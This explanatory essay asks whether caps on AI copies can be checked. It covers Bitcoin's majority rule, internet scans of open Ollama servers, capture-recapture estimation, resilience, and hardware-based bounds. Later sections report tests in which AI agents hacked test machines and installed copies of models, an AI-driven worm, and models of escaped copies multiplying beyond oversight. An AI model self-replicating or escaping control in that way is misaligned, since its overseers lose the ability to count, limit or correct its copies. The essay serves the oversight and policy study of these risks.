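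Computing power matters when two valid records conflict, for instance because somebody has sent the same coin to two sellers. Nodes then follow the valid chain that took the most work to build. In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, Satoshi Nakamoto assumed that honest participants have more computing power than any group of attackers working together. If neither side has any other advantage, honest participants therefore need more than half of the total.

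Suppose attackers control a share *q* of the computing power, honest participants control *p* = 1 − *q*, and the attackers' chain is *z* blocks behind. If *q* is less than *p*, the probability that the attackers ever catch up is (*q*/*p*)<sup>*z*</sup>. Attackers who are six blocks behind have about a 1 in 530,000 chance of catching up if they control 10 percent of the power, and about a 1 in 160 chance if they control 30 percent. If they control half or more, they will eventually catch up.

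Attackers with a majority of the computing power could therefore reverse their own payments or keep other people's out of the record. But as Nakamoto pointed out, they couldn't create coins out of nothing, because honest nodes would reject the invalid blocks. The limit on coins thus depends more on whether users run software that checks it than on who has the most computing power. Some simple wallets lack this protection because they check the work behind a chain but not all the payments in it. Users could also change the limit by adopting software with a different one.

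The software must also check the rule correctly. In August 2010, somebody exploited an arithmetic error to create more than 184 billion coins in a single block, and nodes accepted the block. Developers released a corrected version within hours. Miners who used it built a longer chain without that block, which removed the extra coins from the record.

### Why the method suits coins better than agents

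A Bitcoin coin exists only as an entry in a record that other participants accept. Someone who adds a thousand coins to a private copy of the record gains nothing, because nobody else will accept them. Hidden participants therefore can't add to the total. With an ordinary payment cap, by contrast, the firm has to establish that no money moves outside its ledger.

A network of payment agents could copy this arrangement. It might issue 100 tokens a day and divide them in proportion to the work each party puts into a puzzle. A party that did 10 percent of the work would receive 10 tokens, whether it had one account or a thousand, and the parties together could never spend more than that day's 100 tokens plus any left over from earlier days. The puzzles would waste a great deal of electricity, and a party with half the total computing power would get half the budget.

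But the cap would apply only to tokens. Like the budget ledger in the previous section, it wouldn't limit payments agents make by other means or the number of copies that run. Nobody knows how many people or computers take part in Bitcoin, and its rules don't limit that number.

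## Counting copies of openly released models

A copy of an openly released model, unlike a bitcoin, works whether or not anyone else recognises it. No provider sees these copies start, so anyone checking a cap on them has to work out their number from external evidence.

### Downloads and running copies

A model's download total is the easiest figure to find, but it sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of running copies.

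One download can supply any number of copies, so the download count isn't an upper bound on how many exist. A firm can run one downloaded file on 500 machines or pass it on to another firm. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, compares model weights to ordinary software files. People can copy the weights, retrain them, convert them to smaller formats and build them into products that the original developer never sees.

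A download count isn't a lower bound on the number of running copies, because a download may leave no running copy behind. An automated test that fetches the file every night adds 365 downloads a year, even if it deletes the file each morning. Some people download a model and run it once or never. A model with 1,000 downloads could have no running copies or 100,000. Adding up the totals from every download site wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about what happens to the file after each download.

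### What internet scans find

Scans look for the running software itself. Most of the evidence concerns Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't require a password. A scanner contacts internet addresses one after another and requests a list of models from each Ollama server that responds.

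SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps the internet, scanned for Ollama over 293 days and found 175,108 different hosts (machines that answered) in 130 countries. Only about 13 percent, or 23,000 hosts, appeared in more than 100 observations each, and they produced nearly 76 percent of all observations. Another 36 percent appeared once.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a longer series in *Ollama in the Wild*. They scanned all public IPv4 addresses (the older type) every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and obtained data on 362 days. In total, 152,137 addresses in 157 countries and regions answered, but only 16,059 did so on the last day. Of the total, 26.4 percent answered on a single day and 4.4 percent on 180 days or more. The most persistent address answered on 358 of the 362 days.

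On average, 775 addresses appeared and 761 disappeared from one day to the next. That rate would give about 280,000 arrivals in a year, far more than the number of different addresses, so many arrivals must have been addresses coming back.

The yearly and daily figures can give opposite answers about whether a cap has been exceeded. If a regulator allowed 20,000 open servers at once, the yearly total would be more than seven times the limit, but the highest daily count, 16,821, would be within it. The yearly total is also an unreliable count of machines, because an internet provider may give a household a new address every week, and one home server could then appear as 52 addresses.

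The number of servers can also differ from the number of instances, because ten agents can send their requests to one server, and a server that lists four models may be running none of them.

### Too many and too few

Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) shows how much a count can shrink on closer inspection. On one day in September 2025, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts. Many of these offered dozens of unrelated services, which suggested they were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Leaving out hosts with more than 45 services cut the figure to about 10,600. Censys then sent two simple questions to the models on the remaining hosts. Only about 1,500 hosts answered at least one, though some of the others may just have been slow. Xu and colleagues avoided sending prompts to other people's machines, so they confirmed that the 16,059 servers they counted could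 list models, but not that the servers could run them.

Scans also miss servers. Censys found more than a quarter of its Ollama servers on ports (numbered entry points for network traffic) other than the default. Xu and colleagues checked only the default port. Counts also depend on the search tool. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) repeats a search the security group Cisco Talos ran on Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices. The search returned 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025 and over 25,000 in April 2026. The article attributes part of the increase to better indexing, and that part must be large, since Xu and colleagues were already finding more than 10,000 servers a day in 2025.

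A newer scan by the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, according to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). That is less than half the last daily count by Xu and colleagues. Some servers may have closed, but the two scans probably also differ in what they can detect. Germany had the most servers in Rapid7's scan, whereas China had the most in Xu and colleagues' data. China also had a little over 30 percent of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study, according to The Hacker News (2026).

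Rapid7 also found signs of outside access on 54.8 percent of the servers. Anyone who can reach an open server can load models onto it, so even an honest owner may not know which models are on it. On 3,091 servers, the model list included markers such as "zzvitals-beacon", apparently left by outsiders. A regulator counting copies of a particular model therefore couldn't rely on the listed names alone.

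Broader searches produce larger numbers but also count things other than models. Censys (2026) reports more than 294,000 addresses that expose at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. One of the tools, LiteLLM, forwards requests to models elsewhere, so an address can be counted without hosting a model. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), which covers several programs for running models, found more than 210,000 services with no valid domain name, which makes their owners harder to trace.

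The largest gap comes from Ollama's default setting, under which a server accepts requests only from its own machine. None of these scans can detect such a server, so someone can hide a copy just by keeping the default. Xu and colleagues note that the scans also miss servers behind firewalls, servers behind gateways that require a login, and servers that use only IPv6 addresses. They therefore measured only the servers that people have left open, on purpose or by mistake.

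### Estimating what the scans missed

Ecologists use *capture-recapture* to estimate how many animals live in a place when they can't catch them all. They catch some, mark and release them, and later count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The method also works with two lists of people or two scans of the internet.

Suppose scan A finds 600 hosts, scan B finds 500, and 100 hosts appear in both. Scan B has found 100 of the 600 hosts from scan A, or one in six. If it also found one in six of all the hosts there are, its 500 hosts are a sixth of the total:

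600 × 500 / 100 = 3,000

The scans found 1,000 different hosts between them, so the estimate adds 2,000 that neither found.

*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the assumptions that such estimates usually need. One is that the population doesn't change between scans, but about 6 percent of open Ollama addresses change each day. Suppose half of the 3,000 hosts leave after scan A and the same number of new ones arrive. Scan B still finds 500, but only about 50 of them were in scan A, so the estimate doubles to 6,000.

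Another assumption is that appearing in one scan doesn't change a host's chance of appearing in the other. Two scans of the same port tend to find the same hosts, which makes the estimate too low. Very different searches can make it too high. For example, the security company Intruder searched public certificate records for names that begin with terms such as "ai" or "llm". That search can't find a server with no name, even if a port scan finds it easily.

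The usual method also assumes that every host has the same chance of appearing in a given scan. Suppose that 5,000 more hosts sit behind firewalls and can never appear. Scan A still finds 600 hosts and scan B finds 500, with 100 in both, so the estimate is still 3,000, but the true number is 8,000. More scans of the same kind would only measure the reachable 3,000 more precisely.

Sun and colleagues replace the assumption that the scans are independent with a range of possible values for the *odds ratio*. Of the 600 hosts in scan A, 100 were also in scan B and 500 weren't, so their odds of appearing in scan B were 1 to 5. Of the hosts that scan A missed, 400 were in scan B and an unknown number *U* weren't, so their odds were 400 to *U*. The odds ratio is the first odds divided by the second, or *U*/2,000. It is 1 if the scans are independent, and higher if they tend to find the same hosts.

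| Assumed odds ratio | Hosts that neither scan found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 3.5 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

An analyst who is sure that the odds ratio lies between 0.5 and 2 can report a total of between 2,000 and 5,000, plus some allowance for chance. The firewall example has an odds ratio of 3.5, which is outside the analyst's range. The scans can't help the analyst choose a better range, because every row of the table fits the scan results equally well.

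### A lower bound but no upper bound

Hosts that are very hard to find cause the same problem as hosts that no scan can reach. Suppose one population has 3,000 hosts, and each scan has a one in six chance of finding each of them. A second population has the same 3,000 hosts plus a million others, each with a one in a billion chance of being found in a given scan. About 99.8 percent of the time, two scans will find none of the extra million, so their results will look just like results from the first population. A method that gives an upper limit of 4,000 for the first population will therefore nearly always give the same limit for the second, which actually has 1,003,000 hosts. The same would happen with a billion extra hosts if each had a one in a trillion chance of being found.

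Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, prove a general result of this kind. They study how many classes, such as species, a population contains when a sample has missed some of them. Every class has some chance of being detected, but the chances differ in unknown ways. They prove that any method whose upper limits are right 95 percent of the time for every such population must often give an infinite limit. By their formula, when the average chance of detecting a class is one in three, the limit must be infinite at least 74 percent of the time. They state that their techniques can be extended to population sizes, but they don't give that proof.

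A sample can give an estimated lower bound that is higher than the number observed. If the sample contains *n* classes, of which *n*<sub>1</sub> appear once and *n*<sub>2</sub> appear twice, one such bound is *n* + *n*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/(2*n*<sub>2</sub>). Mao and Lindsay apply this approach to a cholera epidemic in an Indian village, where some infected households had no recorded case. Of the 55 households with cases, 32 had one case and 16 had two, so the formula gives 55 + 32<sup>2</sup>/(2 × 16) = 87 infected households. The total number of households in the village is an upper limit, but it comes from knowledge of the village, not from the case data. For AI models, the supply of suitable hardware might provide a similar limit.

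Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, suggest estimating only how many members of a population have more than a chosen chance of being captured. In the firewall example, 3,000 is a good estimate of the number of hosts that scans can reach, but not of the total.

### What an auditor can say about a cap

Suppose a cap allows 5,000 servers at once. Counting the firewalled hosts, the total is already over the cap, even though the estimate is only 3,000. If the cap were 900, the 1,000 different hosts found in the two scans would be enough to prove a breach, provided they were all real servers running at the same time. If the cap were 2,500, the estimate would suggest a breach, but that conclusion would depend on the estimate's assumptions.

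Scans can therefore prove that a population exceeds its cap, but not that it complies. Formal monitors have the same limitation when new runs can keep arriving. Scans have it even if no new copy ever starts, because they may not reach every copy that is already running.

A regulator could instead cap only the servers that scans can reach. That would be much easier to check, but an owner could comply by closing a port and leaving the model running. Between April and July 2025, the daily count in Xu and colleagues' data fell by 32 percent. The scans can't show how many of the missing servers had shut down and how many had only become unreachable.

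Better security would add to this uncertainty. Xu and colleagues recommend that cloud companies warn customers whose Ollama servers are open to the internet. Ten providers account for almost 47 percent of the observations, so a few companies could reach many of the owners. If those owners restrict access, their servers will drop out of the count.

### Protecting the likely targets instead

One reply is to give up on capping openly released models and strengthen whatever they might be used to attack. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the general case for this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs protection that doesn't depend only on making models behave well or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They want a broad set of defences and call resilience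 the most neglected part of it today. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) had already proposed resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks.

Others have reached similar conclusions. The think tank IFP argues that AI safety researchers have paid too little attention to solutions that assume dangerous capabilities will spread quickly, partly because their instinct is to stop the spread. According to RAND, resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe and pass more easily from one system to another. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures as examples of resilience against disease. The foundation also wants to help protect important organisations from cyberattacks when they can't afford the defences that large companies buy.

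The scans support part of this argument. SentinelLABS concludes that the open servers are spread over so many networks and jurisdictions that no central authority could turn them off. But a good defence can work without anyone knowing how many copies there are. If a hospital confirms by phone every request to change a supplier's bank details, a forged request should fail however many copies could have written it.

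But the number of copies still matters when a defence is imperfect. A filter that stops 99.9 percent of fraudulent messages lets through one when 1,000 are sent and 1,000 when a million are sent. A phone line for confirming payments can also be overwhelmed. The hospital can measure the attempts that reach it and prepare for more, but a scan of the internet can't give it an upper limit on future attempts. And some harms have no single target to protect. If copies of one model have the same fault and all sell the same stock at once, a kind of failure that worries Nagaraj and Lee, each sale may look harmless to the broker who handles it.

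A government that relied on resilience instead of a cap could say that its hospitals were harder to defraud than a year ago, but not how many copies of the models were running or how much they did altogether. A bank can still limit what leaves its own accounts, and a hospital can report how many attacks it has detected and stopped. Adding up such reports wouldn't give the models' total activity, because nobody has a list of all the targets and some attacks go unnoticed.

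## Copies that make further copies

An internet scan counts the servers that are open on the day of the scan. The count stays roughly right if few servers start or stop in the following weeks. But if AI systems can start further copies without human help, the number running later also depends on how fast they multiply. Checking whether a cap holds today then requires both the scan's count and an estimate of growth since the scan.

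### Replication tests in 2026

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) found that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, but that they succeeded at many of the separate steps and were improving rapidly. Three studies in 2026 reported greater capability.

In May, the Berkeley AI safety group Palisade Research reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that AI agents had broken into test machines and installed working copies of a model, which could then do the same to new targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent, and two openly released Qwen models in between 6 and 33 percent. Claude and GPT-5.4 installed copies of Qwen rather than of themselves, so a count used to enforce a cap on Claude copies would not have risen.

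In June, a Toronto-led team reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that an AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, had spread through a mixed test network. The worm ran on computing power stolen from the machines it infected and used no commercial AI service, so the limits that providers enforce on their own servers could not have slowed it.

In Anthropic's October study, described earlier, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was one of the models that completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic projected that small models (fewer than 30 billion parameters) would be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. It expected them to spread slowly.

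Palisade also tested under favourable conditions. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, described the test environments as "like soft jelly in many cases". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that O'Reilly thought the results might look far less frightening in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. Copying a model also creates a lot of network traffic. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copying it to a hundred machines means moving 5.4 terabytes. A company that monitors its network should notice that much traffic, but the owner of a household device such as a smart oven probably wouldn't.

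GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* identifies the main bottleneck as developing rare exploits that spread without user action and work against widely used software. Success against weak targets is little evidence that a model can develop such exploits. Palisade's researchers reply that the trend matters more than the current limitations, and Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that success rates rose sharply within a year.

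Even a realistic success rate would not be enough to calculate a growth rate. Suppose each copy makes one attempt a day, a third of attempts succeed, and defenders remove 10 percent of copies a day. The population then grows by about 23 percent a day and doubles in a little over three days. If each copy makes only one attempt a week, the population gains less than 5 percent a day and loses 10 percent, so it shrinks. A forecast also has to include how often copies make attempts and how quickly defenders remove them, and both depend on the networks the copies reach.

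### How a count expires

Suppose a scan finds 1,000 copies, and their number doubles every four days. By the time someone reads the report 20 days after the scan, the number has doubled five times, to 1,000 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 32,000. In general, *N* copies with a doubling time of *d* days become *N* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> copies after *t* days.

Four days is an illustrative figure, and the answer depends heavily on it:

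| Doubling time | Copies 20 days after a count of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 days | about 102,000 |
| 4 days | 32,000 |
| 5 days | 16,000 |
| 10 days | 4,000 |
| 60 days | about 1,260 |

If the original count is 10 percent too low, so is the forecast. But if the true doubling time is three days instead of four, the forecast is too low by a factor of three. If replication is as slow as Anthropic expects, a count could stay useful for weeks.

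If the number of copies doubles every *d* days, a count of *N* copies remains evidence of compliance with a cap of *C* for *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*C*/*N*) days. With a doubling time of four days, a population counted at 1,000 reaches a cap of 10,000 after about 13 days. Raising the cap to 20,000 adds only four days. If the scan missed half the copies, the population reaches the original cap after about nine days instead of 13. The formula assumes that growth continues at the same rate, which it can't do once suitable hardware runs out.

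### Escapes from a growing fleet

Unauthorised copies can grow in number even if they are bad at copying themselves. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows this with a source–sink model, in which one population keeps supplying another that would die out on its own.

Let *H*<sub>*t*</sub> be the number of authorised copies in generation *t*, and *U*<sub>*t*</sub> the number of unauthorised ones. The model has two rules:

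- *H*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *aH*<sub>*t*</sub>. The authorised population grows by a factor *a* each generation.
- *U*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *bU*<sub>*t*</sub> + *cH*<sub>*t*</sub>. Each unauthorised copy leaves *b* unauthorised successors on average, where *b* is less than 1. Each authorised copy also produces *c* unauthorised copies on average.

Suppose a firm starts with 1,000 authorised copies and no unauthorised ones, with *a* = 1.2, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.01. The numbers in the table are averages, so they can be fractions.

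| Generation | Authorised copies | New escapes | Successors of earlier escapes | All unauthorised copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 14.4 | 8.5 | 22.9 |
| 10 | 6,192 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 88.4 |
| 20 | 38,338 | 319.5 | 228.2 | 547.7 |

When there are no unauthorised copies at the start, the general formula is:

*U*<sub>*t*</sub> = *H*<sub>0</sub>*c*(*a*<sup>*t*</sup> − *b*<sup>*t*</sup>)/(*a* − *b*)

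For generation 20 this gives 10 × (1.2<sup>20</sup> − 0.5<sup>20</sup>)/0.7, or about 548 copies.

Every lineage of escaped copies dies out. One escaped copy leaves an average of 0.5 copies after one generation, 0.25 after two and about 0.001 after ten. The chance that any of its descendants are still running after ten generations is therefore at most about 1 in 1,000. The unauthorised population still grows, because each generation of the firm's fleet is larger than the last and produces more escapes.

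The unauthorised population eventually grows by 20 percent per generation, the same rate as the authorised one. An investigator who sees only the unauthorised copies might conclude that they are successfully replicating themselves, and concentrate on removing them. That would help less than reducing *c*. If defenders halve *b* to 0.25, about 404 unauthorised copies still exist at generation 20. Even if no escaped copy leaves any successor, there are still 319, all from the latest generation of escapes. Halving *c* instead halves the total to 274.

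If the authorised population stays at 1,000, ten copies escape each generation. The unauthorised population stops changing when losses equal arrivals. With *b* = 0.5, half the unauthorised copies disappear each generation, so the population settles at 20.

The figure of 20 copies is an average, and the actual number may be higher. Cadotte uses Markov's inequality, under which the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches some threshold is at most its average divided by that threshold. For a cap of fewer than 100 unauthorised copies at once, the chance of a breach in any one generation is therefore at most 20 percent. A regulator may find that too high, and the chance over many generations could be higher.

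### When the total stays finite

A population that stays at 20 copies may satisfy a cap on the number running at once, but the total that have ever escaped keeps rising. At ten escapes per generation, the total reaches 1,000 after 100 generations. If each escaped copy can do some harm before it disappears, this total may matter more than the number running at once.

Let *F*<sub>*t*</sub> be the number of new escapes that generation *t* produces, whatever their cause, so that *U*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *bU*<sub>*t*</sub> + *F*<sub>*t*</sub>. Let *S* be the sum of the unauthorised population over all generations, which counts a copy once for every generation in which it is running. The condition for a finite *S* follows in four steps:

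1. One escape contributes 1 copy in its first generation, *b* in the next, *b*<sup>2</sup> in the one after, and so on.
2. These contributions add up to 1/(1 − *b*). With *b* = 0.5, each escape contributes 2 in total.
3. Adding the contributions of any copies present at the start and of all later escapes gives *S* = (*U*<sub>0</sub> + *F*<sub>0</sub> + *F*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub> + …)/(1 − *b*).
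4. Since *b* is fixed and less than 1, *S* is finite exactly when the total number of escapes is finite.

In the source–sink model, the authorised population therefore has to shrink if *c* stays constant. With *a* = 0.9, the authorised copies add up to 1,000/(1 − 0.9) = 10,000 over all generations. One percent of them, or 100, escape, so *S* is 200. With *a* = 1 or more, the total number of authorised copies is infinite.

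The total number of escapes can grow without limit even if the number per generation approaches zero. Cadotte considers escapes that fall in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The unauthorised population then tends to zero, but the sum of that series has no limit, so *S* is infinite. In practice this may not matter for a long time. If the first generation produces ten escapes, the total passes 100 only after more than 12,000 generations. A regulator with a fixed deadline would do better to calculate the total up to that date.

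### What the certificate assumes

Cadotte turns this reasoning into a *certificate*, a proved limit together with the assumptions on which it depends. The certificate can give different kinds of copies different weights. If every copy counts equally, it requires three things:

- Apart from newcomers from outside, the expected authorised population in each generation is at most *q* times the previous one, where *q* is less than 1. This must hold under every rule for making copies that the system might use, including rules that copies alter and pass on.
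- The total number of newcomers over all time is at most some fixed number *A*.
- Each authorised copy produces at most *l* unauthorised copies per generation on average, whatever has happened before.

The first two assumptions limit the sum of the authorised population over all generations to (*H*<sub>0</sub> + *A*)/(1 − *q*). Multiplying this by *l* gives the limit on the expected number of escapes. In one of Cadotte's examples, a service starts with 100 coding agents, admits no newcomers, and has *q* = 3/4. The agents therefore make at most 400 attempts in total to create successors. If at most one attempt in 20 produces an unauthorised copy, the expected number of escapes is at most 20. This limit covers only direct escapes, so limiting their descendants requires a separate bound such as *b*.

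Covering every rule is necessary because two rules that each shrink a population can make it grow when they alternate. Suppose copies run in two pools. Under rule A, each copy in pool 2 leaves two successors in pool 1, and copies in pool 1 leave none. Rule B is the same with the pools swapped. Either rule alone empties both pools within two generations, so testing each rule separately would miss the growth that comes from alternating them. If the operator alternates the rules, starting with rule A and one copy in pool 2, the population doubles every generation and reaches about 1.1 trillion after 40.

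A certificate for all time cannot cover a service that stays the same size indefinitely, because the certificate's assumptions imply that the expected authorised population shrinks towards zero. If the coding service admits even one new agent per generation forever, the number of agents stays small but the expected total of escapes grows without limit. The calculation for a fixed period can include a growing fleet. In the earlier example, the 1,000 authorised copies and their successors produce about 1,867 escapes in the first 20 generations. That is more than three times the number of unauthorised copies running at the end, so even a perfect count at generation 20 would leave out most of the escapes.

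A firm could establish some of the assumptions. It can count its authorised copies if its own launcher starts them all, and it can limit newcomers at the launcher. A conserved budget for registered descendants can also limit their spending. The launcher could enforce the value of *q* too, though a firm that wants a growing fleet would have little reason to accept that value.

The escape rate is much harder to measure, because the escapes that matter most are those nobody detects. If monitoring catches only one escape in ten, the true rate is ten times the observed one. If 3,000 independent controlled trials produce no escapes, a standard statistical bound puts the rate below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. That bound holds only if agents behave the same way in deployment as in the tests, and even a rate of 0.1 percent would allow about 187 escapes in 20 generations of the growing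 fleet.

Measurements of *b* have a similar problem, because investigators can follow only the escaped copies they find, and those may be the easiest to remove. If the hidden copies survive longer or copy themselves more successfully, the measured *b* will be too low. Cadotte acknowledges that leaked weights and independently run versions can fall outside the model, and says that checking the assumptions at the scale of real agents is an open problem.

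An escape rate that was accurate when measured can also become out of date. In another of Cadotte's examples, a population has nine copies that each have a 1 percent chance of producing an unauthorised copy, and one with a 51 percent chance. The average is 6 percent, below a certified limit of 11 percent. Each safer copy leaves one successor per generation, while each riskier copy leaves two. The average rises to 10.1 percent after one generation and 16.4 percent after two, which is over the limit. It rises because the riskier kind makes up a growing share of the population, even though no copy has become riskier. Someone would therefore have to keep measuring the mixture of copies, or certify the whole population at the highest individual rate.

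### Populations that grow only when they are large enough

So far, we have assumed that *b* does not depend on the number of unauthorised copies. If copies help one another, a small group may die out while a larger group of identical copies grows.

Cadotte simulated two lineages whose members leave an average of 0.75 successors when they have no partners. Each lineage began with 256 agents. Alone, each shrank in all 32 runs, to an average of about 3 percent of its original size after 12 generations. When agents could produce additional offspring after meeting a member of the other lineage, both lineages grew in all 32 runs, to nearly 20 times their original size on average. Testing either lineage alone would therefore have led to the wrong forecast for the two together.

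Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, study a single population of agents that cooperate to obtain computing resources. In each time interval, the *N* agents make one joint attempt to expand. It succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), and a success adds an average of κ new agents per existing agent. The population also loses a fraction μ of its agents in each interval. Expected gains are κ*p*(*N*)*N* and expected losses are μ*N*, so the population grows when *p*(*N*) is greater than μ/κ.

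If the agents worked separately, each would have the same chance of success regardless of how many others there were. The population would grow at any size if that chance exceeded μ/κ and shrink at any size if it was lower. With cooperation, the chance rises as the population grows, so there can be a threshold size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

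Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls by a fixed proportion each time the population doubles. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the chance of success for a tested group of *N*<sub>0</sub> agents, the critical size is:

*N*<sub>crit</sub> = *N*<sub>0</sub> × [(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − μ/κ)]<sup>1/β</sup>

Here β describes how much the agents gain from cooperation. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents have a 10 percent chance of success and need a 20 percent chance for their population to grow. With β = 0.035, each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4 percent. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)<sup>1/0.035</sup>, or about 463. A laboratory that tests 16 agents would see them decline, even though a group of 500 would grow.

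The threshold is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from results that OpenAI published for one of its models on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. With those values, the same example gives thresholds between about 88 and 1,780 agents. Each estimate uses results for just 1, 4 and 16 agents, and the test does not measure whether agents can establish new copies, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that their formula is plausible.

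The threshold may not exist. If a shared communication channel limits how much work a group can do, adding agents eventually stops helping, and the chance of success may never become high enough for the population to grow. If agents in large groups interfere with one another, growth can stop again at a larger size. With one set of parameter values, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents and shrinks outside that range.

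Crawley and Tanaka don't establish that any current population is near a threshold, but they note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, while its published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions, measuring how their abilities change, and estimating the threshold again for each new model. A laboratory can do this with agents on its own servers, but it can't control how quickly the number of copies run by others grows.

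The threshold makes undercounting more serious for a cap. Suppose the critical size is 463 and a regulator knows of 400 cooperating copies. The model predicts that they will die out if there are no others, but that the population will grow if another 100 hidden copies work with them. The regulator may not be able to tell which is true by watching for a short time, because growth and decline are slow near the threshold. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, a population of 400 shrinks by about 0.4 percent per interval, while one of 500 grows by about 0.2 percent.

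A list of newly started copies could also miss part of the growth. Crawley and Tanaka count an agent as a new member when it begins to help the population expand, even if it was already running for another purpose, so the population can grow by recruiting registered copies while the number of running instances stays the same. They count a controller and its internal subagents as one member when the group acts as a single system.

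## Bounding hidden instances by the hardware they need

Copies can multiply only while there are machines to run them on, so the available hardware puts an upper limit on the number of hidden instances, even if no one has seen them.

Let *H* be the computing capacity that a checker can't account for, and *m* the minimum capacity one instance needs to run. Hidden instances have to share *H*, and each takes at least *m*, so at most *H*/*m* of them can run at the same time.

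To use invented numbers, suppose one million accelerators (chips built for AI) are unaccounted for, and each can serve 50 instances at once. Then at most 50 million hidden instances can run at the same time. If engineers make the model efficient enough for each chip to serve 500 instances, the limit rises to 500 million, even though the number of hidden chips hasn't changed.

The value of *m* is easy to get wrong. A chip that serves 50 instances at a comfortable speed might serve 500 at a tenth of that speed, and a copy saved to disk needs no processor until someone runs it again. The limit therefore applies only to copies that run at or above a minimum speed, which the regulator has to choose.

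Counting only missing chips also underestimates *H*, because an operator can run an unlisted copy on a machine that inspectors have visited. If inspectors know of 10 million chips but can't explain 1 percent of the work those chips do, the unexplained work adds the equivalent of 100,000 chips, or 5 million instances in the same example.

### How many chips there are, and where

The research institute Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the stock had tripled within a year. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months,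 or 12 million if it takes six.

The total has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that rate holds through 2026, that year's sales will add about 33 million H100-equivalents, bringing the total to roughly 53 million.

These totals are estimates too. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two. The count includes chips that owners have retired, which makes it too high, though this is acceptable for an upper limit. But it covers only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), and leaving out the others makes it too low.

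Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI searches news reports, building permits and satellite images for data centres to add to its database. In satellite images, large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database estimates that the listed sites held 46 percent of the world's operating AI capacity by 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered only 13 American sites, with about 15 percent of the world's stock. Many sites that draw less than 100 megawatts still go undetected. Some large ones can too, since a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

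A regulator may be able to find capacity that outsiders haven't traced. Epoch AI calculates that five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and a government could order them to produce inventories. That would probably reduce *H* more than satellite images could. But an inventory shows only who owns the chips, and cloud companies rent out much of their capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* can also assign a "significant minority" of the world's total only to a category called "Other".

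### Smuggled chips

American export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

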